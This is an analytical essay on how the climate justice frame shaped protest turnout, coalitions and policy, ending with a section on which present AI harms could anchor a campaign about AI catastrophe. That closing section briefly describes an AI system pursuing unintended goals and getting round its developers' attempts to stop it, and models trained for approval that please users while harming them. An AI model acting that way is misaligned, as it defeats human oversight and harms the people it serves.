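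No one knows how long the effects last outside the survey, either. Marshall thinks that seeing an advertisement twice a month may be worthless and that 30 or 40 times works best, but most of these experiments show a message only once. Real audiences also hear replies from opponents. Potential Energy sensibly tries to allow for this by testing its messages against an opposing one, but those tests also last only minutes.

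The order of the messages changes again when researchers ask about action. Lake Research Partners asked people how likely they were to contact their member of Congress in support of a phase-out. The message about corporate lies produced the largest lift, at 9 points, followed by future generations at 8 and unequal harm at 5. The message about saving money, which had tied for first place on opinion, produced a lift of only 1 point. The differences among the top three are within the margin of error, but the drop in the money message is not. That drop is at least consistent with Gamson's view that people need indignation to act and that self-interest or agreement is not enough.

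People who say they might write to Congress may never do it. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Mann and Falk, 2025) went a little further by looking at what people would share. It tested 17 interventions, some of which encouraged people to think about the future, on 7,624 people. The interventions that emphasised social relevance did the most to make people share news articles.

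In the megastudy, participants could also do a tedious task that paid for real trees to be planted. None of the eleven interventions, including the letter to a child, made them do more of it. Reading about the damage from climate change made people plant fewer trees, even though it made them 12% more willing to post about climate change on social media, the largest gain for any outcome in the study.

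## What the shift did to the movement's size and alliances

Supporters of the climate justice frame say it brought in Indigenous nations, unions, faith groups and environmental justice organisations that had rarely marched for the climate before. Critics say it required supporters to agree with more positions, tied climate action to one political party and set activists against each other.

### The People's Climate March

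On 21 September 2014, two days before a UN climate summit, several hundred thousand people marched through Manhattan. The organisers had expected 100,000. They first counted 310,000 and later revised the figure to 400,000, and 1,574 organisations registered, according to the sociologist Dana Fisher in *Studying Large-Scale Protest*. *What September 21st Showed*, a commentary from the American left, counts at least 75 unions that endorsed the march.

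The New York climate march is probably the best evidence that the justice frame widened the alliance. In Copenhagen five years earlier, the movement's two wings had barely cooperated. Falzon, Maron and colleagues took part in the New York march weekend as both activists and researchers, and describe it in *To change everything, it takes everyone* (2018). The campaign groups 350.org and Avaaz called the march and provided most of the money, but a host committee did much of the organising. Its conveners came from the New York City Environmental Justice Alliance and ALIGN, a coalition of local unions and community groups. One convener told the researchers that the committee had decided the message, date and route.

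The crowd was less diverse than the list of organisations. Fisher's team gave a questionnaire to every fifth adult in the assembly areas, and 468 people completed it. For 37% this was their first protest in at least five years, so the march reached beyond habitual protesters. But most respondents were highly educated and called themselves liberal. In a separate survey of just over 1,000 marchers, The Society Pages (2017) found that 71% were white, compared with 62% of Americans. Black people made up 7% of the marchers and 13% of the population, and Latinos made up 7% of the marchers and 17% of the population. The national comparison understates the gap, because nearly half of Fisher's respondents came from the New York area, and only about a third of New York City's residents are white.

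It is hard to say how much of the turnout the frame produced. Hurricane Sandy had flooded New York in 2012, and *What September 21st Showed* credits the storm with making many city unions aware of the problem. The march also had no named culprit or concrete target. Falzon and colleagues think this helped, because each group could bring its own explanation of what was wrong. Activists who wanted to name a culprit held a separate protest, Flood Wall Street, the next day. The alliance was broad partly because it had adopted only the half of the climate justice frame about present victims.

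New York had another large climate march in September 2023, this time with a specific demand in its name, the March to End Fossil Fuels. It drew 75,000 people, according to American University's *Taking the Temperature of Global Warming*. The smaller crowd does not show that the more specific demand kept people away, because a pandemic and many other events had happened in between.

### Standing Rock

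The 2016 protest at Standing Rock started from a local grievance. Energy Transfer Partners, a Texas company, planned to run the Dakota Access oil pipeline under the Missouri River just upstream of the Standing Rock Sioux reservation, which takes its drinking water from the river. Planners had earlier rejected a route near Bismarck, a mostly white city, partly because of the risk to the city's water supply.

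In April LaDonna Brave Bull Allard, a tribal historian, opened a protest camp on her land, and young people from the reservation ran to Washington with a petition. By late autumn the camps held perhaps 10,000 people, according to rough estimates by organisers and reporters, and some 300 tribes had sent members or messages of support. Police made more than 700 arrests.

Standing Rock had everything Gamson thought an injustice frame needed, including a named adversary and a decision that somebody could still reverse. Climate groups presented the dispute as part of a global fight over fossil fuels, and donations and visitors arrived from many countries. But the tribe based its case mainly on water, treaty rights and sacred sites, and would have had just as strong a case if burning oil did not warm the planet. Climate campaigners were therefore joining an Indigenous movement at least as much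 as the tribe was joining the climate movement.

Opposing a particular project also divided the unions, which had not been asked to choose sides in New York. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, backed the pipeline for its construction jobs, while National Nurses United and the Communications Workers of America sided with the tribe.

The Army refused permission for the river crossing in December 2016, but the new Trump administration granted it two months later, and oil began to flow in 2017. Energy Transfer later sued Greenpeace over its part in the protests. In 2025 a North Dakota jury awarded the company more than $660 million, which the judge cut to about $345 million. An organisation that supports a frontline community can evidently be held liable for very large damages, even if it did not lead the protest.

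### The partisan gap

Gallup has asked Americans since the 1990s whether the effects of global warming have already begun. The share saying yes has changed as follows:

| Year | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 52% | 48% | 4 |
| 2008 | 76% | 42% | 34 |
| 2021 | 82% | 29% | 53 |

The justice frame cannot have started the split. The gap grew by 49 points, and 30 of those came before Copenhagen, when climate justice was still a minority position even among activists.

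Party leaders and industry money are better explanations for the early years. Oil, coal and car companies paid for a campaign against the Kyoto Protocol in the 1990s. The sociologist Robert Brulle later identified 91 American organisations that opposed climate action, with a combined income of about $900 million a year, although they spent much of it on other causes. Brulle and two colleagues compared changes in public concern between 2002 and 2010 with the weather, the economy, news coverage and the behaviour of politicians, and found that cues from politicians had the largest effect and extreme weather had very little. Merkley and Stecula studied decades of news coverage and found that statements by Democratic politicians tended to come before increases in Republican scepticism. This suggests that Al Gore could have put Republicans off the subject whichever frame he used.

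After 2008 the gap grew by another 19 points, but this time 13 of them came from Republicans becoming less likely to say that warming had begun. The justice frame could have contributed, since it was spreading in the same years.

I think the justice frame deepened a political division that other people had created. The Green New Deal, a plan that combined emission cuts with jobs and help for frontline communities, is an example. Researchers at Yale and George Mason University found that 64% of Republican voters supported it in December 2018, when few had heard of it. By April 2019 only 44% did, and support was lowest among the Republicans who had heard most about it. Between the two surveys, Democrats had introduced it in Congress, and Republican politicians and Fox News had attacked it. Republicans seem to have reacted to its sponsors more than to its contents, as the British experiment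 on the plan's label also suggests. Still, a programme of large-scale redistribution was always likely to find sponsors in only one party.

### A longer list of causes

Adding causes can shrink a movement. Suppose 70% of the people who want climate action also agree with a group about policing, and 70% of those agree with it about Israel. Only 49% then agree with it on all three issues. But each cause can also attract people who would not have joined for the climate alone. The net effect depends on how many such people join and on whether members tolerate disagreement.

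Critics of the shift often cite the Sierra Club, an American conservation group. In a 2017 statement titled "To Change Everything, It Takes Everyone", its director, Michael Brune, urged it to take up more issues (Deseret News, 2025). The club now also works on voting rights, criminal justice and reproductive health care. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the club had lost 60% of the four million members and supporters it counted in 2019. *The Green New Deal fades as climate activism evolves* (Weigel, 2026) connects the club's loss of donors and members with its focus on antiracism.

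The timing fits, but national politics is another plausible explanation. American environmental groups tend to gain supporters under hostile presidents and lose them under friendly ones, and the count of four million dates from Trump's first term. Without a comparison with similar groups that stuck to conservation, nobody can say how much of the loss came from the new causes.

Some critics on the left think the justice frame made the coalition too narrow. In *Climate Change is (still) Class War*, Huber argues that the Green New Deal could have become a programme for the whole working class. He complains that the Biden administration instead reserved part of its climate spending for "disadvantaged communities", and that much of the money went to NGOs that claimed to represent them.

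### The dispute over Gaza

Fridays for Future's international account and its German branch had clashed over Israel before the war. In January 2023 the international account posted a tweet that accused Israel of apartheid and included the words "Yallah Intifada!", according to Jüdische Allgemeine's *Fridays for Future's Tweets against Israel*. A conservative member of parliament called on Luisa Neubauer to distance herself from the tweet.

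The day after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, the German branch of Fridays for Future said it was "outraged" and urged supporters to join solidarity marches. Thunberg held a sign reading "stand with Gaza", though The National (2023) reports that she later said she opposed Hamas's "horrific attacks". Later that month the movement's international Instagram account accused Israel of "75 years of oppression and ethnic cleansing of Palestinians", and Neubauer replied that the German branch disagreed. The Irish Times (2023) describes pressure on the branch from both sides. The Central Council of Jews in Germany wanted it to break away and change its name, while one of its own spokeswomen, Elisa Bas, wrote of a "pogrom mood" towards Palestinians in Germany.

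In November Thunberg told a climate rally in Amsterdam that there was "no climate justice on occupied land". The justice frame can lead climate activists to speak about Gaza in this way, because if warming is one of many wrongs that powerful people do to powerless ones, silence about another looks inconsistent. An appeal to grandchildren does not create that commitment. But the German branch talks about climate justice too and came to a different conclusion, so the frame did not make the dispute inevitable. Germany's history made the dispute far more bitter there than it might have been elsewhere.

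DW's *Fridays for Future in Germany has a new strategy* (2024) calls the dispute over Gaza "perhaps the most serious blow" to the movement in Germany and reports that some local groups dissolved. The New Arab also describes a weakened movement, but stresses mainstream activists' continued support for Israel. These are judgments by journalists and activists, and neither outlet measured how many people left because of the dispute.

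### Why the German strikes shrank

Turnout provides a partial check. These are the organisers' figures for nationwide strikes in Germany:

| Strike | Participants | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 1.4 million | The peak |
| November 2019 | 630,000 | Before the pandemic |
| September 2021 | 620,000 | Two days before a national election |
| September 2023 | 250,000 | Three weeks before the Hamas attack |
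| September 2024 | 75,000 | Almost a year into the war |

Nobody can verify these counts, as Jungle World pointed out about the 2021 figure, but police estimates in Berlin fell similarly. Police estimated that about 20,000 people joined a strike there before the 2021 election and 2,000 to 3,000 joined one before the February 2025 election, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Fridays for Future pre-election climate protest in Berlin attracts far fewer participants*.

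Turnout halved within ten weeks of its peak, before the pandemic. Siebler, Schmidt and colleagues argue that school strikes had become familiar and were no longer news. Covid then ended the weekly protests on which the movement had built its identity. By September 2023 the strike was 82% smaller than at its peak, so the later quarrel over Gaza cannot explain most of the decline. It may explain part of the further 70% fall over the next year, the steepest in the table. Inflation, the debate over immigration and large demonstrations against the far right also competed for attention in those months.

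Repression probably matters more for other kinds of protest. Researchers at Universität Hamburg list prosecutions, police violence and exhaustion among the pressures on German activists, and say protests have declined since police cleared the village of Lützerath for a coal mine in January 2023. In Britain, a judge sent Extinction Rebellion's co-founder Roger Hallam to prison in 2024 for conspiring to block a motorway. Such sentences are more likely to deter people from sitting down in a road than to deter pupils from joining a legal march.

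The German branch also gained an ally as it shrank. Since 2023, it has campaigned with the trade union ver.di for better pay and public transport, which gives bus drivers an immediate reason to care about climate policy. The protest researcher Dieter Rucht told DW he expected the cooperation to stay limited to a few subjects.

### How anti-capitalist the movement became

Another explanation is that the movement drove people away by turning against capitalism. In *Anti-Capitalism in the Climate Movement?*, Nulman (2025) tested how anti-capitalist it had become. He searched the European web pages of Friends of the Earth, Greenpeace, Extinction Rebellion and Fridays for Future from 2012 to May 2023 for words such as "capitalism" and "free market", then read and coded the results sentence by sentence.

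Of 2,964 documents, 44 (1.5%) criticised capitalism as a system. The share was 0.4% in 2020 and 3.9% in 2022. Greenpeace's annual share never exceeded 2.2%. Fridays for Future's reached 60% in 2022, but that was three very similar documents out of five. But the tone hardened. Friends of the Earth complained in 2012 that markets "too often" destroyed habitats, and in 2018 it published an article calling the abandonment of capitalism a necessity.

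Nulman counted only English-language pages and excluded attacks on particular companies, so his figures understate how often these groups blamed someone. He also left out speeches and social media, where Thunberg was blunter. Still, Fridays for Future's pages contained no anti-capitalist frame in 2018 or 2019, so an official anti-capitalist message cannot explain why turnout halved that autumn.

### Climate organisations in 2025 and 2026

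350.org, which had called the New York march, announced in November 2025 that it would cut its global staff by about 30%. Jellema (2025), in *Time for Change*, attributed the cuts to pressure on funding. Colman (2025), in *Green group 350.org suspends US operations*, reports that the group also suspended its work in the United States and kept only three positions there. Independent local groups that use the 350 name kept operating, and Bell (2025), writing for the Massachusetts group, counts more than 70 staff among them.

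The experience of the Sunrise Movement, the American youth group best known for promoting the Green New Deal, suggests that a clear culprit may not be enough to mobilize people. In early 2025 it launched a campaign to make polluters pay for climate disasters, and planned to approach the public right after each one. Its director, Aru Shiney-Ajay, says in *Rising to the Moment* that the campaign had a focused message and "easy to villainize targets", yet getting it started "felt like pulling teeth". Young people were more worried about authoritarianism, so Sunrise made opposing it the group's main cause. She reports that students then turned out in record numbers, but she was defending a decision her team had already made, and she gives no membership figures.

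The change also had drawbacks. Weigel quotes the donor Alex Soros complaining that Sunrise took his foundation's money and "now all they do is talk about Palestine". Other American campaigners have turned to energy bills. Their message is closer to the ones about household costs that did well in Potential Energy's tests than to the case frontline communities make.

In *What's Next for the Climate Movement?*, Fisher (2026) describes the movement as in abeyance, a state in which activists keep their organisations alive until politics becomes more favourable. She blames the pandemic and the growing repression of peaceful protest. Sunrise members occupied the office of Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer on 12 November 2026, but Fisher thinks it is too soon to call this a revival. She notes that only one of the group's four current campaigns is directly about the climate. She expects activism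 to return once "enough people experience the effects of the climate crisis firsthand". Early evidence from Germany is discouraging. Böhm reports that the November strikes in both Bremen and Hamburg were smaller than in earlier years, despite that summer's deadly heat.

Established organisations have fared better than the street movement, at least in Germany. Sperfeld et al. (2024), in *Die Entwicklung der Umweltorganisationen*, report that the nature conservation union NABU had about 830,000 members at the end of 2022, more members than the country's two largest parties combined. Greenpeace had 621,000 supporting members. Most of these members pay a subscription and never march, but their money pays hundreds of staff between waves of protest.

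Environmental groups, trade unions and rights organisations marched together at COP31 in Antalya on 14 November 2026. This was close to the alliance that advocates of climate justice had wanted since the Bali principles. Mutsila (2026), in *'Matter of life and death'*, reports that activists from countries including Uganda and Nepal demanded climate finance as grants and accountability for the banks that fund fossil fuels. Police put the crowd at more than 7,000, according to The Straits Times' *Thousands rally against COP31 as climate talks hit midpoint* (2026), whereas organisers claimed about 100,000 at the equivalent march in Glasgow in 2021. Some of the gap may be because police estimates usually run lower than organisers' claims, and because officers in Antalya searched everyone before letting them join.

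## What the shift did to climate policy

A frame can affect how much climate policy governments adopt, as well as who pays for it and who benefits. For example, a legislature that keeps its carbon price but reserves a third of the revenue for poor districts changes who benefits without cutting emissions further.

Either effect is hard to show because we can't compare how the same law would have fared under each frame. The main American laws that campaigners credit to climate justice all passed where Democrats controlled the legislature, which is also where campaigners are most likely to talk about justice. Party control could therefore explain both the laws and the language. Disasters could also explain both, since a flood gives campaigners current victims to point to and gives politicians a reason to act whatever campaigners say. Washington State comes closest to a fair comparison. Its voters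 decided on two similar carbon taxes two years apart, and climate justice groups mostly opposed one and helped write the other.

### Two carbon taxes in Washington State

In 2016, the economist Yoram Bauman led the campaign for Initiative 732 in Washington State. The measure would have taxed carbon dioxide at $15 a ton, rising to $25 after six months and eventually to $100. The state would have returned the money by cutting the sales tax, cutting taxes on manufacturers and topping up the earnings of low-paid workers. Bauman hoped moderates and conservatives, as well as liberals, would support a tax that didn't increase the state's total revenue.

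*Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* (Anderson, Marinescu and Shor, 2019) describes how this split the state's environmentalists. The Alliance for Jobs and Clean Energy, a large coalition of environmental, labour and social justice groups, wanted to spend carbon revenue on green jobs and poor communities. Most of its members either opposed I-732 or, like the Sierra Club, declined to support it. They thought spending would poll better than tax cuts, and they complained that Bauman had left social and environmental justice groups out of the design. They also feared, reasonably, that the measure would reduce state revenue. Legislative staff calculated a loss of $675 million over four years, according to Eos' *Carbon Tax Initiative Fails in Washington State*, though Bauman's group projected a small gain.

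After I-732 lost, the Alliance wrote Initiative 1631. It also set a starting charge of $15 a ton, but the charge was described as a "fee" and the revenue was directed to clean energy, water, forests and local communities, overseen by a public board.

| Measure | What would happen to the money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| I-732, 2016 | Returned through tax cuts and wage top-ups | 40.75% in favour |
| I-1631, 2018 | Spent on green projects and communities | 43.44% in favour |
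| Climate Commitment Act, 2021 | Spent on green projects, with a minimum share for vulnerable communities | Passed by the legislature |
| I-2117, 2024 (repeal of the 2021 Act) | No carbon revenue at all | About 62% against |

Some commentators blamed the justice groups for the first defeat. The Nation's *Progressives Need to Get Over Themselves and Support This GOP-Backed Carbon-Tax Plan* argued that "purist objections" had scuttled the tax. That is unlikely. I-732 fell more than 9 percentage points short, so almost one in six of those who voted against it would have had to switch sides. Two years later the justice groups campaigned for their own measure with unions, the governor and Bill Gates, and its share of the vote was less than 3 points higher.

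Even that small gain may not have come from the justice design. I-1631 also had a friendlier label than "tax", far more money behind it than I-732 had, and a different electorate, since 2018 was not a presidential election year. On the other hand, it faced much stronger opposition. Supporters of I-732 had outspent its opponents by more than two to one. In 2018 the opponents spent $31.6 million, 22 times as much as in 2016 and nearly twice what supporters spent. BP alone gave $13 million. Against weaker opposition, I-1631 might have done considerably better.

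I-1631, the justice design, did 3.3 points better than I-732 in liberal precincts and 0.7 points worse in conservative ones. Bauman's appeal to the centre with I-732 didn't win many conservatives either. Anderson and colleagues measured each precinct's ideology from its votes on unrelated questions such as gun control, and found that it explained about 90% of the variation in support for the carbon taxes.

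Anderson and colleagues also surveyed people across the country just before the 2018 vote. Washington residents were 20 points less likely to support I-1631 than people elsewhere with similar politics and backgrounds, but there was no such gap on eleven other environmental policies. The most plausible explanation is that two real campaigns, with advertisements about energy bills, had put them off. The online sample was not representative, so the exact figure is doubtful, but a loss near 20 points would outweigh the generational message's 11-point lift in the 23-country test, which did not include a reply from an oil company.

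### The law that survived

In 2021 Washington State's Democratic legislature passed the Climate Commitment Act, which Governor Jay Inslee had proposed (Pailthorp 2024, *Voters upheld Washington's major climate law*). The state caps total emissions, lowers the cap over time and makes large polluters buy permits. It must spend at least 35% of the proceeds in ways that benefit vulnerable people in heavily polluted communities, and at least 10% on projects that tribal governments formally support.

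Those minimum shares are the clearest policy gain for climate justice in Washington. But Front and Centered, a coalition of groups led by people of colour that had worked on I-1631, opposed the bill because it relied on trading permits, which the Durban signatories had also rejected. BP, which had paid to defeat the 2018 fee, supported the bill. The justice groups influenced who would benefit, but the most prominent of them lost the argument over what kind of policy to adopt.

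Three years later a hedge-fund manager, Brian Heywood, financed Initiative 2117 to repeal the Act and ban the state from pricing carbon. About 62% of voters rejected it, according to Hu's *Washington voters uphold the state's pioneering climate law*. In *Climate Victory* (2024), the campaign group Evergreen Action celebrated a popular policy that would "hold big polluters accountable".

Voters in 2024 were deciding whether to cancel a programme that had already raised billions of dollars for projects in the state, so the increase from 41% to 62% may not mean that support for carbon pricing grew by that much. "No" also won all three referendums, with 59%, 57% and about 62% of the vote. Some people probably vote against any large change, and by 2024 that meant voting to keep the carbon price. The lesson for advocates may be less about framing than about passing a law through the legislature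 and letting people see what the money funds before they vote on it.

### The Yellow Vests

Protesters in France defeated a climate tax increase by arguing that it was unfair. The government planned to raise its carbon tax from €44.60 a tonne in 2018 to €55 in January 2019 and €86.20 by 2022. In November 2018, hundreds of thousands of people in yellow safety vests blocked roads and roundabouts. Many lived outside the big cities and had to drive to work. President Emmanuel Macron had recently replaced the wealth tax with a much narrower one, and most of the new fuel revenue was not going back to households. In December the government cancelled the increase, and years later the rate was still €44.60.

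The protesters had the kind of injustice frame Gamson describes. The victims were drivers who could not afford fuel, the culprit was a president who had cut taxes for the rich, and the remedy was simple. One of their slogans contrasted the end of the world with the end of the month. Policymakers cannot answer that complaint well by appealing to future generations if the people paying for the policy cannot cover this month's bills.

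Climate justice campaigners can say that they would have designed the tax differently, and their principles cover poor people within rich countries. *From Values to Votes*, a summary of recent Swiss research, attributes the French tax's defeat to perceived unfairness and suggests a remedy. Nine in ten Swiss respondents cared how a policy distributes its costs. Carbon taxes and fossil fuel bans were more acceptable when poorer households were exempt, and strict policies were more acceptable than weak ones.

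This is encouraging, but the choices were hypothetical. In a real referendum in June 2021, Swiss voters narrowly rejected a climate law that would have returned part of a new flight levy and a higher fuel charge to residents. After the Yellow Vest protests, the economists Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre found that most French people would reject even a carbon tax that returned all its revenue in equal shares. Many expected to lose money when they would probably have gained. Washington's voters had likewise put little value on the rebates in I-732. Even a fairly designed policy can lose if people don't believe they will get the money back.

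Macron responded by setting up a citizens' assembly of 150 people chosen by lot and asking it to find ways to cut emissions "in a spirit of social justice". Its members proposed many measures but no increase in the carbon tax. Concern for people living now had therefore changed how the government talked about climate policy and removed one of that policy's main instruments.

### Justice40 and the Inflation Reduction Act

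A week after taking office in January 2021, President Joe Biden launched the Justice40 initiative, ordering federal agencies to aim for 40% of the benefits of certain climate, energy and environmental spending to reach disadvantaged communities. Campaigners had won a similar share for disadvantaged communities in a 2019 New York State law, and Biden adopted their idea during his presidential campaign.

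Justice40 dealt only with who benefits; it added no money and cut no emissions. The 40% target was loose because it applied to "benefits", which agencies could count in different ways, rather than to dollars. A new rail line, for example, might benefit a poor district it passes through, or mainly the commuters at either end. No single figure shows whether the government met its goal. Officials also left race out of the map they used to identify disadvantaged communities to help the policy survive legal challenges, although environmental justice began as a movement against racial inequality.

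Donald Trump revoked Biden's Justice40 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did not need a vote in Congress because it was an executive order.

The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 was much larger, with about $370 billion for energy and climate by early estimates. Congress provided most of it through tax credits for clean electricity, electric cars and factories. Companies could claim larger credits if they paid good wages, used American materials or built in places that had depended on fossil fuels. The Act also included $3 billion in grants specifically for environmental and climate justice, which was less than 1% of the total. Some larger programmes in the Act also favoured poor areas.

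Justice campaigners can fairly claim to have influenced the agenda. The Green New Deal had turned Democrats from taxing carbon towards public investment, and Biden's 2020 platform drew on it. But the Senate was evenly divided, so the Inflation Reduction Act needed the vote of Joe Manchin, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia. He had rejected an earlier, more generous version, and accepted this one after negotiating more support for fossil fuels, including a requirement to offer oil and gas leases before new offshore wind leases. The Climate Justice Alliance, a network of frontline groups, objected that the bill would harm the communities it claimed to help. Arguments about jobs, energy supply and inflation therefore explain Manchin's vote better than the justice frame does, though that frame may help explain why Democrats proposed a climate bill at all.

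Supporters of the jobs argument also expected it to protect the law, because much of the new investment went to Republican districts. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the tax credits. Nearly all of them then voted for the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which cut the green subsidies substantially but did not fully repeal them, as The Dispatch notes. Some credits for nuclear power, batteries and manufacturing survived, but Congress took back the unspent money from the justice grants. The jobs argument seems to have protected policy somewhat better than the justice argument did, perhaps because companies lobbied for the credits and no industry lobbied for the grants.

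### Sending oil companies the bill

The policies closest to the demands of *Greenhouse Gangsters* are the climate superfund laws of Vermont and New York, both from 2024. They borrow from the federal Superfund law of 1980, which makes polluters pay to clean up toxic waste sites whether or not they were negligent. A state calculates what share of emissions came from each large producer's fuel and charges the company that share of the state's climate costs. The state does not have to show that anyone lied, which is the hardest part of the foreknowledge narrative to prove.

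Vermont's legislature passed its climate superfund bill after catastrophic floods in July 2023, and the Republican governor let it become law without his signature. New York's law would have collected a total of $75 billion from companies responsible for more than a billion tons of greenhouse gases between 2000 and 2024 (Drugmand, 2026, *Court Deals A Blow To New York's Climate Superfund Law*). The money would have paid for adaptation within the state.

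New York has not collected any of the money. West Virginia and other Republican-led states sued together with industry groups, and the US Chamber of Commerce and the American Petroleum Institute brought a similar case. On 31 August 2026 a federal judge, Brenda Sannes, struck the law down, ruling that it conflicted with the Clean Air Act and with the federal government's control of foreign affairs. She saw very little difference between the law and New York City's failed lawsuit against oil companies. On 23 September another federal judge, Kevin Castel, reached the same conclusion in a case the federal government had brought, and permanently barred the state from enforcing the law. *Climate Superfund law Faces Federal Setback* (Jones, 2026) notes that an appeal was still possible. The Justice Department's *New York Judge Blocks State of New York’s Unconstitutional Climate Superfund Act* (2026)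 describes a similar federal suit against Vermont.

*Judge blocks NY ‘climate Superfund’ law in closely watched case* (Brown, 2026) suggests that the rulings may discourage other states from passing such laws. But experts in Law360's *High Court Case Looms Over State Climate Superfund Fights* say the Supreme Court's decision in Boulder's case could matter more than either ruling.

Even if the laws survive, they will mostly move costs from taxpayers in fairly rich states to oil companies. A company cannot reduce a bill for fuel it sold in 2005 by selling less in 2027, so the charge gives it little reason to cut production, unless it expects further bills for later years. None of New York's $75 billion would go to the Ganges delta. Campaigners have defended the laws mainly as a way to shift costs from taxpayers to oil companies. After Sannes's ruling, an adviser to Governor Kathy Hochul said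 that taxpayers "shouldn't have to foot the bill", an argument very like the "Unfair Costs" message in Potential Energy's tests.

### The loss and damage fund

Climate diplomats use "loss and damage" for harm that people can no longer prevent or adapt to, such as the loss of a village to rising seas. At COP27 in Egypt in November 2022, governments agreed to create a fund to help developing countries respond to such harm. Rich countries had resisted the idea for decades, and the agreement is probably the largest diplomatic success of the justice framing.

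The demand is older than the frame, though. In 1991, Vanuatu proposed on behalf of small island states that industrialized countries pay into an insurance pool for sea-level rise. *Loss and damage negotiations expose continuing divide over finance* (Hong, 2026) recounts how governments set up a body to study loss and damage in 2013 and a network for technical help in 2019. In the summer of 2022, floods in Pakistan affected some 33 million people. Pakistan happened to be leading the developing countries' negotiating bloc that year, and the European Union dropped its opposition in the last days of the talks. Campaigners had spent years explaining why such a fund was owed, but their influence is hard to separate from that of the floods.

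Rich countries also insisted that the fund's founding texts exclude any liability or compensation. The fund therefore reflects the climate justice frame's view of who is harmed, but not its view of who is responsible. Governments contribute voluntarily, and had pledged only around $800 million by the end of 2025. Anil Markandya and Mikel González-Eguino estimated in 2018 that unavoided climate damage in developing countries would cost $290 billion to $580 billion a year by 2030. The total pledged would cover between 0.1% and 0.3% of one such year's damage. Estimates of need vary enormously depending on what they count, but $800 million would be inadequate under any plausible estimate.

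The Bhote Koshi floods, which hit Nepal and China in late August 2026, tested the fund. Its board held an extraordinary meeting and provisionally set aside $21.6 million for a trial of requests made outside the normal schedule. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) links to an analysis that found Nepal's $20 million claim would cover only 0.7% of the flood's costs, implying a total of nearly $3 billion. In Antalya that November, the Philippines and Arab countries asked for a procedure to release money quickly after a disaster. The EU called such detailed guidance "micro-managing", and negotiators removed the explicit reference to the procedure. New Zealand thought new guidance was premature because the fund had not yet approved its first funding requests. Hong reports that by the end, the mention of adequate and predictable resources was also gone from the text.

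### No deal in Antalya

COP31 ended on 22 November 2026 without its main political agreement. Turkey and Australia, which ran the talks jointly, had drafted an "Antalya pact" with no clear commitment to curb fossil fuels or increase climate finance. Carbon Brief reports that the EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours. Governments still adopted many smaller decisions, including limited ones on loss and damage and on a mechanism to treat workers and communities fairly in the energy transition. Around 80 countries also signed up to a target to get 35% of their final energy from electricity by 2035.

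350.org had urged governments to reject the draft, and it celebrated the outcome in *COP31: People 1 x 0 Polluters* (Singhal, 2026) under the heading "No deal is better than a bad deal". Singhal objects that the draft left out fossil fuels, offered hardly any money for adaptation and promoted carbon capture, which oil companies mostly use to extract more oil. She names Vanuatu and the Marshall Islands among the countries that refused the draft.

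Third World Network, which had endorsed the Bali principles, gives nearly the opposite account. Its article *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) blames the EU for threatening to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. According to the article, many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weak provisions on finance, and more than 100 did not support the EU's demand. One negotiator called the demand hypocritical because Europe was buying gas from Africa.

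Much of Chatterjee and Kung's account relies on unnamed sources, and 350.org had an obvious interest in presenting a failed summit as a victory. Still, despite their different headlines, both accounts fault rich countries for failing to bring money, and Singhal says the EU called climate finance "dead in the water" from the start. New pledges to the Adaptation Fund, which helps developing countries prepare for climate damage, came to only $50.2 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31’s Adaptation Fund receives lackluster support from wealthy nations*. Britain, which rejected the pact as too weak, pledged nothing to the fund.

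Campaigners were probably right that the pact would have achieved little. Its finance section included no figure, and talks on adaptation funding will continue next year under a separate decision. But rejecting the pact did not produce a stronger commitment, and governments also postponed decisions on cutting emissions and on what their national climate plans should contain. *How COP31 became climate diplomacy's 'darkest moment'* (Winters and Bittle, 2026) describes a fierce debate over whether the talks can continue in their present form.

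The dispute divided people who all claimed to speak for climate justice. Governments of low-lying islands believe justice requires an end to fossil fuels before rising seas flood their territory. Poorer countries that still rely on selling gas see this demand, when it comes without money, as another burden imposed by the states that caused the problem. The Bali coalition had demanded both a halt to new fossil-fuel exploration and compensation from rich countries. Governments got neither in Antalya, and each side could accuse the other of injustice.

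## Present victims who could anchor an AI justice frame

The gases behind today's floods are the same ones that climate campaigners fear will do worse later. Campaigners against AI catastrophe can't point to a present harm so directly linked to the one they fear. AI has already harmed many people, though, and some advocates want to build a movement around them. Whether that would help depends on which victims they choose. A bereaved father and a neighbour kept awake by a data centre want different things, and it might be that neither wants what the campaigners want.

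### Five tests

Most fears of AI catastrophe involve one of two mechanisms. Either a capable system pursues a goal its developers didn't intend and gets round their attempts to stop it, or people use AI to kill on a large scale, for instance by making a biological weapon. To anchor an injustice frame about these dangers, a group of victims has to supply five things:

- A nameable person. Somebody in the group can tell her own story, or her family can tell it for her.
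- A harm traceable to AI. She would probably have escaped it if the AI system had not existed or had worked differently.
- A responsible company. Ideally it is one of the handful that build the most advanced systems, since those are the companies whose conduct the campaign has to change.
- A causal link to a feared mechanism. The failure that hurt her is a smaller version of one that could cause a catastrophe in a more capable system.
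- Remedy overlap. The policy that would repair or prevent her harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk.

A person whose harm can be traced to a company is enough for an injustice frame in Gamson's sense. But the frame will not be about catastrophe unless that harm is causally linked to catastrophe risk and some of the same remedies would address both.

Remedy overlap depends on both the victim and the demand. Emission cuts would protect today's flood victims and people in 2150, while a sea wall would protect only today's victims. Demands about AI differ in the same way, so most of the groups below get more than one overlap rating.

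| Candidates | Nameable person | Harm traceable to AI | Responsible company | Link to a feared mechanism | Remedy overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Families of people who died after chatbot conversations | Yes, many | Disputed: chat records exist, but suicide has several causes | Yes: mostly OpenAI | Partial: training for users' approval can produce a model that pleases people and harms them | Low for age limits, moderate for independent testing |
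| People depicted in sexual deepfakes | Yes, but publicity can repeat the injury | Yes: AI made the image | Sometimes: often an obscure app | Partial: people misuse a tool with weak safeguards | Low for removing images, moderate for duties on developers |
| Neighbours of data centres | Yes | Yes for noise and fumes, less clearly for bills | Usually | Weak: the building does the harm, whatever the model does | None for siting rules, possibly high for a limit on total computing power |
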